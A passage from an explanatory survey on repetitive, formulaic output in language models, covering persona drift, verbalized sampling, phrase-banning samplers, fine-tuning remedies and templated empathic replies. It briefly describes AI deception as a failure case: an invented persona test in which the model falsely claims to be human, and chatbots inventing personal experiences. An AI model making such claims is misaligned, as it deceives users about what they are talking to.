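- In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen judge giving one overall score had a strict accuracy of 0.36 on the hardest set. With separate scores for how the reply approached the task, its attitude to the other person and its style, accuracy was 0.61 or 0.62.

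Judge models can also err by undervaluing role-play. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi. In one reply the chatbot plays along, and in the other it explains that it is an artificial intelligence. Six of seven people preferred the in-character reply and the seventh had no preference, but 12 of 21 judge models preferred the other reply. The judges mostly agreed with the people that the in-character reply was more creative. Using such judges in preference training could teach a model to avoid role-play that its users enjoy.

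### An illustration: ten turns with a sardonic editor

In an invented example, a system prompt tells a model to speak as a retired newspaper editor who answers in at most two sentences, is dry and hard to impress, and says so when an idea is bad. This persona is demanding because sarcasm was among the traits furthest from Llama's default, SFT weakened impoliteness in Olmo 3, and reward models tend to favour longer answers.

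| Turn | What the user wants | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinion on a weak slogan for a bakery | Nothing is likely to go wrong yet, so this reply sets the standard for length and bluntness |
| 2 | An opinion on leaving a job, with no savings, to sell candles | Caricature: a sour joke followed by the encouragement that the default persona would give |
| 3–6 | A spreadsheet formula, a packing list, a recipe and an email | Drift: replies grow longer, and the dryness shrinks to an opening remark |
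| 7 | The safe daily dose of a painkiller | Return to the default voice: a bulleted list of cautions in a neutral tone |
| 8 | To know, sincerely, whether a person is replying | Conflict with honesty: the editor claims to be human |
| 9 | Comfort after a parent's death | Poor judgement: a joke at the user's expense, or a stock paragraph of reassurance |
| 10 | An opinion on another weak slogan | Drift, if the reply is longer or kinder than the one in turn 1 |

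Some departures from the persona in this table are appropriate. At turn 7, a complete answer may need more than two sentences, though the editor could still give it in a dry voice. At turn 8, the model should stop claiming to be a person, but it can stay terse. A good editor would also speak differently at turn 9, so keeping strictly to the persona there would make the editor a kind of caricature.

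Two extra runs would help identify the cause of a failure. In one, the researcher gives the model the same ten requests without the persona. If the verdict on the candle business is the same, the persona changed only the wording. In the other, the researcher keeps the persona but asks for an opinion on the second slogan in a new conversation. If that answer is short and blunt but the one at turn 10 was long and kind, this suggests that the earlier turns caused the change. If both answers are long and kind, the second slogan may be better than the first, or the model may never have followed the persona reliably. Repeating each run several times would show which differences are larger than the ordinary variation between samples.

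## What makes answers less formulaic

Someone who wants less formulaic answers can change the prompt, the way the software picks tokens, or the model's training. Anyone can change the prompt, but changing how tokens are picked requires access to the model's probabilities, and changing the training requires access to its weights.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling alongside their account of typicality bias. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. For a text cancelling dinner, the prompt might be:

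> Write five texts telling Sam I can't make dinner tonight. State a probability for each, and include only texts with a probability below 10%.

The user or a short program then picks one of the five. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lower threshold produced more varied answers.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. If the request is for one joke, that reply is a very common joke, but if it is for jokes with probabilities, the reply is a spread of jokes similar to the spread in the base model's training text. To check this, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities. Its average probabilities over ten attempts closely matched how often each state appeared in a large training corpus. When they asked for states without probabilities, the model repeatedly gave answers like California and Texas.

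The researchers collected 30 answers to each request for a poem, story or joke, and used embeddings to measure how varied the answers were. Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. In one example, three stories that had to open with "Without a goodbye" all began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at the turntables.

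People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the need to ask for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers when asked for up to 100, and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

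Verbalized sampling takes more computation because the model writes five answers for every one the user needs. The basic version also lowered quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided this loss when they could reason first or continue over several turns. They also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller models.

In a test on Tülu 3 70B, changing the prompt recovered much of the variety lost in post-training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety on poems. After DPO, it scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base model's score. Post-training had therefore made many poems unlikely without removing the model's ability to write them.

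### Telling the model what to avoid

A user tired of one construction can forbid it. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 texts in Italian. Half of the prompts included a line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid "not X but Y" and similar forms. The table shows the number of these constructions per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Ordinary prompt | With the extra line | Reduction | p-value |
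|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Boggia notes that the new averages are close to the human rates in Italian, which are about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument. But the models differed widely. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction, while Haiku still used it about half as often as before.

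Vaguer instructions may not work. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd character names, repetition increased in 13 of them, although the average change was not significant. Boggia, by contrast, named the unwanted pattern and told the model what to write instead.

Boggia also tried two methods that use more computation. Generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest such constructions cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, but this method was almost bound to show an improvement because Boggia used the same detector to choose the draft and measure the result. Asking the model to rewrite its draft cut the rate to zero.

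### Is prompting enough?

*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that preserving variety would require changes "at the model training level". It based this on a test in which most answers to the same request remained very similar under min-p sampling, a way of filtering out unlikely tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is not evidence about prompts, and point out that the study didn't test any training remedy.

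To compare prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using the original wording and five alternatives fixed in advance. In one alternative, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. They measured "effective rank", roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' pooled answers. It also produced the shortest answers, so length doesn't explain the gain.

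There is less evidence that the prompts produced new ideas. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could classify, but the proportion of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

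These results disprove the strongest version of the Hivemind claim, that only retraining can increase variety, at least when variety is measured with embeddings. A weaker version still holds, because prompts seem to recover only part of the variety that training removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for several stories at once made Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 chat models more varied, but still much less varied than their base models. Users also shouldn't have to know the right wording, although a company could put it in the system prompt.

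### Why temperature and min-p recover little

Raising the temperature does little to vary a model's answers if its probabilities already strongly favor a few options. When Springer and colleagues raised the temperature of ordinary fine-tuned models, story quality fell, and beyond a certain point the stories stopped becoming more varied.

Min-p sampling tries to make high temperatures safer by removing unlikely tokens. It keeps token *i* only if

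pᵢ ≥ m · p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and *m* is a fraction chosen by the user. With *m* at 0.1 and a top token at 99%, any other token would need a probability of 9.9%, but only 1% is left for all of them together. Min-p therefore leaves a single option in the places where the model has collapsed most.

The evidence that min-p increases variety is weak. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings that the method's inventors collected. The reanalysis found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary samplers in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

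### Banning phrases by backtracking

The simplest way to ban a word is to block its first token, but this can also block other words that start with that token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", the ban also removes "cat". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared before blocking it.

They first had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and looked for words and phrases that were far more common than in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. When a phrase on the resulting list appears in new text, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and draws again:

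p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The setting *s* runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). Intermediate settings still allow a word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and at some point "tapestry" has a probability of 99% and the next most likely word, "mural", has 0.05%. With *s* at 0.2, "tapestry" falls to 0.99% but is still about 20 times as likely as "mural". A min-p filter then removes "mural", so the essay can mention tapestries. With *s* at 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

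The sampler could remove every banned pattern from Gemma's stories, even when the list contained 8,000 patterns, without lowering GPT-5's ratings of the writing. Blocking the first token of each pattern instead cut the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler can also search for sentence patterns, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen model's output.

The sampler's backtracking reduced output speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, although few users would need lists that long. The sampler also needs access to the probabilities of alternative tokens.

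### Training the ban into the model

Paech and colleagues avoid the slowdown by training the model on the sampler's corrections. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, "Elara" is the rejected next token, and "Nadia" and "Freya" are among the accepted ones.

Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), raises the scores of the accepted tokens until they beat the rejected one by a set margin, and then stops. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on the same pairs with FTPO and with DPO:

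| Training | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Without the stopping rule, FTPO removed 98% of the patterns on another list, but the quality score fell to 19.6. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage, so the researchers trained less of it and removed only 66% of the patterns. Language models gave all the quality ratings, and Paech and colleagues call for human readers to repeat the test.

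### Small adapters

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the software adds a small correction to selected weight matrices:

W′ = W + α · BA

*W* is an original matrix, and *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices that the developer trains. The coefficient α sets the strength of the correction, and setting it to 0 turns the adapter off.

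Boggia trained two adapters to reduce "not X but Y" in Italian. The first used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers. It could distinguish the emphatic answers from the plain ones in training, but on new prompts the rate of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second used supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The comparison is too small to show that supervised fine-tuning is generally better at reducing the construction, and the second adapter also had more data. Boggia checked only informally that the second adapter's texts still made sense.

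### Preserving the base model's range

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer, but it also teaches the model which subjects and settings its example answers favour. Springer and colleagues try to separate the two by writing the probability of an answer as

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here *z* is a short description of the content, such as its topic, location and characters. *R* is the probability of choosing that content, and *Q* is the probability of expressing it in a particular way. The aim is to keep *R* from base training and let post-training change only *Q*. The method, called annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

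1. During base training, the developer puts tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" before each passage of text.
2. During supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them.
3. When answering a user, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that follows them. The software can hide the tags.

The researchers trained models of three sizes and scored the variety of their stories on eight features, including genre, location and the main character's name.

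| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were within about 1.5 points of those after ordinary fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues also tested directly whether narrow training examples cause narrow answers, which the Olmo 3 comparison had left open. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied topics wrote stories on more varied topics. This effect was much weaker in annotation-anchored models.

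The main drawback is that developers can't add this method to a finished base model. Without the tags during base training, the 1-billion-parameter model scored only 7.06. Another language model also has to tag the base training text, which is a large job. The models in these tests were far smaller than commercial chatbots, so the results may not apply to them.

### Changing the reward

To stop reinforcement learning from favouring answers that the reference model already found likely, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, y₀. Every answer *y* that meets the threshold then receives a new reward:

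r̄(y) = r(y₀) + β · [log π_ref(y₀) − log π_ref(y)]

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y) / β) = π_ref(y₀) · exp(r(y₀) / β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *y*, so all good answers become equally likely. If three equally good phrasings start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and β is 0.1, they receive bonuses of 0, 0.07 and 0.18, and each ends up with a third of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

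MARA treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, so a low threshold would promote mediocre ones. It also makes complete answers equally likely, rather than the ideas in them. If there were a hundred good ways to word a metaphor of time as a river and only one good way to compare time to a thief, most answers would still use the river.

Other methods build variety into the training data or give the model explicit controls. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Diverse Preference Optimization, which selects preference pairs by rarity as well as quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that call for different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and finds that this keeps mathematical and programming solutions more varied during later reinforcement learning.

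### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Fine-tuning can also replace the chatbot's usual voice with a particular writer's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

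Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human passage with a model's without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of comparisons that the model's passage won, converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
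| Expert | Writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Writing quality | 57% | 70% |

The experts rejected the prompted passages but preferred the fine-tuned ones, though only by a narrow margin on quality. A leading AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike of prompted text. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

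Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, excluding any human editing. Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on. Many authors have sued AI companies for training on their books without permission, so the method may also carry legal costs.

This experiment tested short passages and did not measure how much the fine-tuned models repeated themselves. A model trained on one novelist's work might sound nothing like a chatbot and still open every story the same way.

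### When one habit replaces another

Banning an option redistributes its probability among the others. Suppose a model names its heroines Elara 60% of the time, Mara 30% and Nadia 10%. If a user bans Elara and the other two names keep their relative proportions, Mara rises to 75%. The chance that two stories share a heroine's name then increases from 46% to 62.5%.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a milder version of this "balloon effect". They gave each of 20 models a list of its 20 most common character names and told it not to use them. Without the ban, two characters had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name, almost all of it due to names that were already common. The ban cut the contribution of those names to 0.2%, but newly common names, such as "Hemlock", which Gemma used 44 times, added 1.4%. This was the highest such figure for any of the eight strategies.

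On these figures, overall repetition fell by more than three quarters, though the paper concludes that banlists "do not remove slop". The new names were often odd, and the share of characters with a name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. The ban made repetition worse in Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, and "Zorvath" appeared 78 times.

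Their own method, speculative naming, adapts to new favourites as they emerge. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names and then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. Software chooses set *i* with a weight of

p̂ᵢ · exp(−λ · sᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the model's stated probability and sᵢ measures how common the names are in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run. With λ at 0, the method ignores past names and relies on verbalized sampling alone. That was enough to cut repetition by 89%. Even so, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout one Qwen model's run of 209 stories. A strict version, which rejects any name that reaches 2% of characters, cut repetition by 95% overall and kept the share of real names close to its original level. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

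Substitution also happens after training: the version of Gemma trained with FTPO avoided its banned names but repeated other names instead. Controlling names doesn't fix other kinds of repetition either. When the researchers counted opening phrases, the instruction to avoid clichéd names left most of them as repetitive as before, and in one case it raised the most common opening's share from 32.5% to 53.8%.

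### Aiming for the human rate

People also write "not X but Y" and reuse names, so a rate of zero would be unnatural too. Boggia argues that the target should be the human rate for each genre, which corresponds to an Epanorthosis Index of 1. An adapter is useful here because its strength can be adjusted. The table shows how often "not X but Y" appeared per 10,000 words of Italian at different adapter strengths.

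| Adapter strength (α) | Oratory | Argument | Promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Human rate | about 14 | about 12 | not measured |

No single strength suited every genre. At 0.75, argumentative text matched the human rate, while oratory had none of the constructions. Promotional text got worse before it improved. Each figure comes from only two prompts with six answers each, so the exact settings are unreliable.

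Claude already uses the construction less often than people do in informal English answers, so a general ban would improve the speeches but could make those answers even less like human ones.

The same problem affects names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that their strict method repeats names less often than human fiction does, and they suggest a milder setting for anyone who wants repetition closer to that of human fiction.

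Human rates are also hard to measure. Boggia's Italian detector overcounts the construction in human text, so the true human rates may be well below 12 and 14. In that case, an adapter tuned to those figures would still leave the construction in too many places.

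## The template in supportive replies

Supportive replies can be repetitive without sharing any wording. A chatbot might use entirely different words to reply to messages about a divorce and a failed exam, yet in both replies express sympathy, restate the problem, call the reaction understandable and then give advice. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked for this kind of repetition by labelling what each phrase in a reply does for the reader.

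### Ten empathic tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues call a phrase with one such function an empathic tactic. They drew up a first list of tactics from psychological research on empathy and social support, and three raters revised it into a list of ten while coding real replies. The template uses the letters shown in the table.

| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | States the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
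| Validation (V) | Affirms or normalises the reader's feelings | "That makes sense" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the reader's situation or feelings | "You said you just left your job" |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises the reader's strength, worth or ability | "You've got this" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Puts the situation in a different light | "This is temporary" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
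| Information (I) | Gives a fact or a resource | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Questioning | Asks about the reader's feelings or situation | "What happened?" |
| Assistance | Offers the writer's own help | "My mom could pick you up" |
| Self-disclosure | Shares the writer's own experience | "That happened to me too" |

One sentence can contain several tactics. In "It's understandable that you feel overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. "You're not alone" counts as validation unless the writer goes on to describe a similar experience.

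The first of the two studies used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven people with a degree in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each wrote 101. The second study used 1,000 other posts. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and its 2,962 model replies came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Together the studies cover 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people.

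The three raters independently coded 100 of the first study's replies and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them then coded the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the second study's replies. On replies that people had already coded, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.70 out of 1. It scored 0.84 on advice but only 0.59 on validation and 0.45 on reappraisal. Some of these errors don't affect the main result, because the template accepts either validation or paraphrasing at the start of a reply.

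### Reading the template

The researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, one for each tactic in order, and counted several pieces of advice in a row as one. They then searched the strings for common sequences, using the notation that programmers use to search text. The basic template, Pattern 1, is

^ X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

The ^ marks the start of the reply. A question mark means the item before it is optional, square brackets enclose alternatives, and a plus sign means one or more of them in any order. The reply may therefore open with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases or validates one or more times. Another expression of feeling or some encouragement may follow, and after that come advice, information or more paraphrasing.

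Here is an invented reply to someone who has failed a driving test for the third time:

| Phrase | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression | X? |
| "you failed your driving test again." | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
| "It's completely understandable" | Validation | [PV]+ |
| "that you dread telling your family." | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
| "You have real determination." | Empowerment | [XE]? |
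| "You could ask your instructor for a mock test," | Advice | [AIP]+ |
| "since practice under test conditions can calm nerves." | Information | [AIP]+ |
| "One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver." | Reappraisal | Not in Pattern 1 |

Pattern 1 allows seven of the eight tactics, and the longer patterns allow all eight. The longer patterns add a block of validation, feeling, encouragement or reappraisal, [VXER]+, followed by another [AIP]+ block. Pattern 5, the longest, includes this pair of blocks twice. A reply that fully matches a shorter pattern also counts as a match for Pattern 5.

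| Writer | Matches Pattern 1 | Matches Pattern 5 | Share of each matching reply that Pattern 5 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
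| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

Pattern 1 is easy to match. Paraphrasing appears in two of its blocks, so a reply that validates a feeling and then restates the problem fits without giving any advice. The pattern also needs to fit only the beginning of a reply, and it covered 36% to 60% of the text of the model replies that matched it. Pattern 5 is stronger evidence because it describes most of what the models wrote and excludes far more of the human replies.

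The second study is the fairer test, since the researchers developed the template on data from the first. The match rate stayed almost the same for Llama but fell from about 90% to 60% for Qwen, so newer models don't all follow the template equally closely.

The low rates for people show only that they seldom follow this particular template. They could still have one of their own, such as describing a similar experience and then explaining what helped. In the first study, people and models used a similar number of tactics per reply (about 5.5 for people and 5.1 to 5.5 for the models), but the models chose the same ones much more consistently. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, paraphrased in every reply and gave advice in 96% of them.

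### What the models leave out

Even Pattern 5 does not include self-disclosure, questions or offers of help. A reply to the same learner driver could consist entirely of these, as in this invented example: "I failed mine four times. Which part went wrong? I can take you out to practise on Sunday."

In the first study, Qwen2.5 asked questions in about 1% of its replies, GPT-4 Turbo in 6% and Llama 3.1 in 11%. GPT-4 Turbo never offered help. None of the three models' replies included personal experience, while 17.2% of the psychology graduates' replies and 68.2% of the Reddit comments did. This difference probably explains much of the gap in match rates between Reddit commenters and models, because a personal story near the start of a reply breaks the pattern.

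Leaving out self-disclosure is honest because a chatbot has no personal experiences, such as failing a driving test, to disclose. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people might find a chatbot's claim to such an experience strange or deceptive. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly rejected a reply in which the model claimed to be feeling down too.

A chatbot can honestly offer help as long as it can do what it offers. It can't give anyone a lift, but it can offer to draft a difficult email or keep talking. It can also honestly ask what happened. The template keeps "I'm so sorry", which is harder to defend as honest than a question would be, because it states a feeling and whether a model has anything like feelings is disputed. But people also say it as a courtesy, so readers may not take it literally.

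The lack of questions may matter more to users than the lack of stories. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people felt understood when a chatbot went beyond repeating their words or recognised a feeling they hadn't stated. They also valued a chatbot that listened before offering solutions. They could feel understood without believing that the chatbot cared about them. A reply that only paraphrases the message and then goes straight to advice offers little of what they described.

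### How people rate the replies

People like the replies despite the template. In the first study, 500 people rated replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20, and those by psychology graduates averaged 3.71. Gueorguieva and colleagues had copied the design from *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), which had found the same result with older models. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effect sizes reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) favoured AI, by an average of about half a standard deviation.

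Length doesn't explain the difference in the first study, since Llama 3.1 scored higher with replies that averaged 147 words, while the graduates' averaged 234. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that the template explains the models' success, but the ratings alone can't establish this. A more direct test would compare the ratings of the 40% of graduates' replies that matched Pattern 5 with those of the rest.

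Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually better than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. Averaging would make replies both good and alike, but it can't be the whole explanation because an average of human support would surely include some personal stories. Post-training has probably removed them.

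In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using AI-generated replies that they attributed either to a person or to AI. The Hebrew University Psychology Department reports that participants found identical messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. One explanation is that people value empathy partly because the giver gives up something to offer it, such as the hour a friend spends listening, while a chatbot gives up nothing.

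An AI label can lower readers' ratings of a reply, but it doesn't always cancel the advantage of AI text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI-written relationship advice to human-written advice, regardless of the label. But 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have noticed the label.

People's prior preferences also affect their ratings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

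People who were given the AI they had chosen rated the conversation as more empathic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI had a clear advantage only in satisfaction. A judge model's ratings showed no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to the two groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. The general finding that AI text seems more empathic may therefore depend partly on hiding the source, or on asking people who are already happy to talk to a machine.

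### An uneven comparison

The human replies in these comparisons came from strangers, not the people most of us would turn to. The psychology graduates earned $18 to $30 an hour and wrote 10 to 17 replies each, pretending to be a close friend of someone they had never met. A few may have used a chatbot, which would make the human replies look more like the models'. The Reddit commenters were anonymous volunteers, and the sample included only popular comments of at least 100 words, which excludes short replies a friend might send, such as "Oh no. Can I ring you?" Shi and colleagues also compared the AI with strangers.

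The instructions also differed. Gueorguieva and colleagues told the models to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, but gave the human writers no target length. A short limit could encourage a model to fit sympathy, advice and encouragement into one reply. But the models often did not keep to the limit, and GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the graduates' average.

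All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and none had a persona instruction or any memory of the user. More recent models nearly always took a comforting stance in the earlier comparison of advice on Reddit, but that study didn't measure the order of tactics, so it doesn't show whether newer models still follow this template.

The most important limitation is that raters saw each reply on its own, so they couldn't object to repetition across replies.

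### Repetition within a conversation

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the ten tactics to whole conversations. They used 322 real conversations in which someone sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and 50 conversations between people. For each tactic *T* they calculated its "stickiness":

stickiness = P(*T* in this reply | *T* in the previous reply)

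The average was 0.50 to 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for people. An embedding-based measure of similarity between consecutive replies was nearly the same for models and people, so it would not have detected the repetition.

Part of the gap comes from how often each tactic appears. A model that gives advice in 80% of its replies will often do so twice in a row even if each reply is independent of the last, and these models gave advice in 64% to 89% of theirs. Zhan and colleagues therefore also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had lacked it. The previous reply made a large difference for the models but little for people, which suggests that frequency alone doesn't explain the models' repetition. Length may still contribute to the gap, because the human replies averaged only 21 words and two tactics, leaving little room for overlap.

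The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their replies, compared with 42% for people. Tests of single replies may therefore underestimate how often chatbots ask questions.

Users who met more of this repetition were less willing to come back, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show that the repetition put them off. To reduce it, Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with a reward that had two parts:

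R = quality + D_KL(Q_t ‖ P_t−1)

Q_t is the mix of tactics in the current reply and P_t−1 is the mix in the one before. The second term is larger when the two mixes differ, so the model earns more by changing its approach. The quality score came from a reward model trained on preferences between counselling replies. These are the results for the larger Qwen3 model, with the human replies for comparison:

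| Method | Stickiness | Overall empathy score (1–5) | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.57 | 3.75 | 75 |
| Prompt that lists the tactics already used | 0.40 | 3.78 | 73 |
| Training for quality only | 0.67 | 4.62 | 205 |
| Training for quality and change | 0.42 | 4.67 | 170 |
| Human replies | 0.27 | 2.90 | 21 |

Training for quality alone made the model more repetitive. People's preference for replies that follow a certain template could explain this, but the replies were also nearly three times as long, which left more room for the same tactics. Adding the second term reversed the increase in repetition without reducing quality. The model also gave less unwanted advice and encouraged users to say more.

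According to the paper's summary, this method beat every alternative on both measures. However, telling the model which tactics it had already used reduced stickiness slightly more. Training the smaller Qwen3 model for quality and change left its stickiness unchanged at 0.51. A judge model gave all the empathy scores. Each reply continued a fixed transcript of a human conversation, so the test can't show whether the trained model would keep varying its tactics over a conversation of its own.

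### Weeks of use

The largest test of whether a warm manner loses its appeal over time is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They steered the activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed personal matters and others politics.

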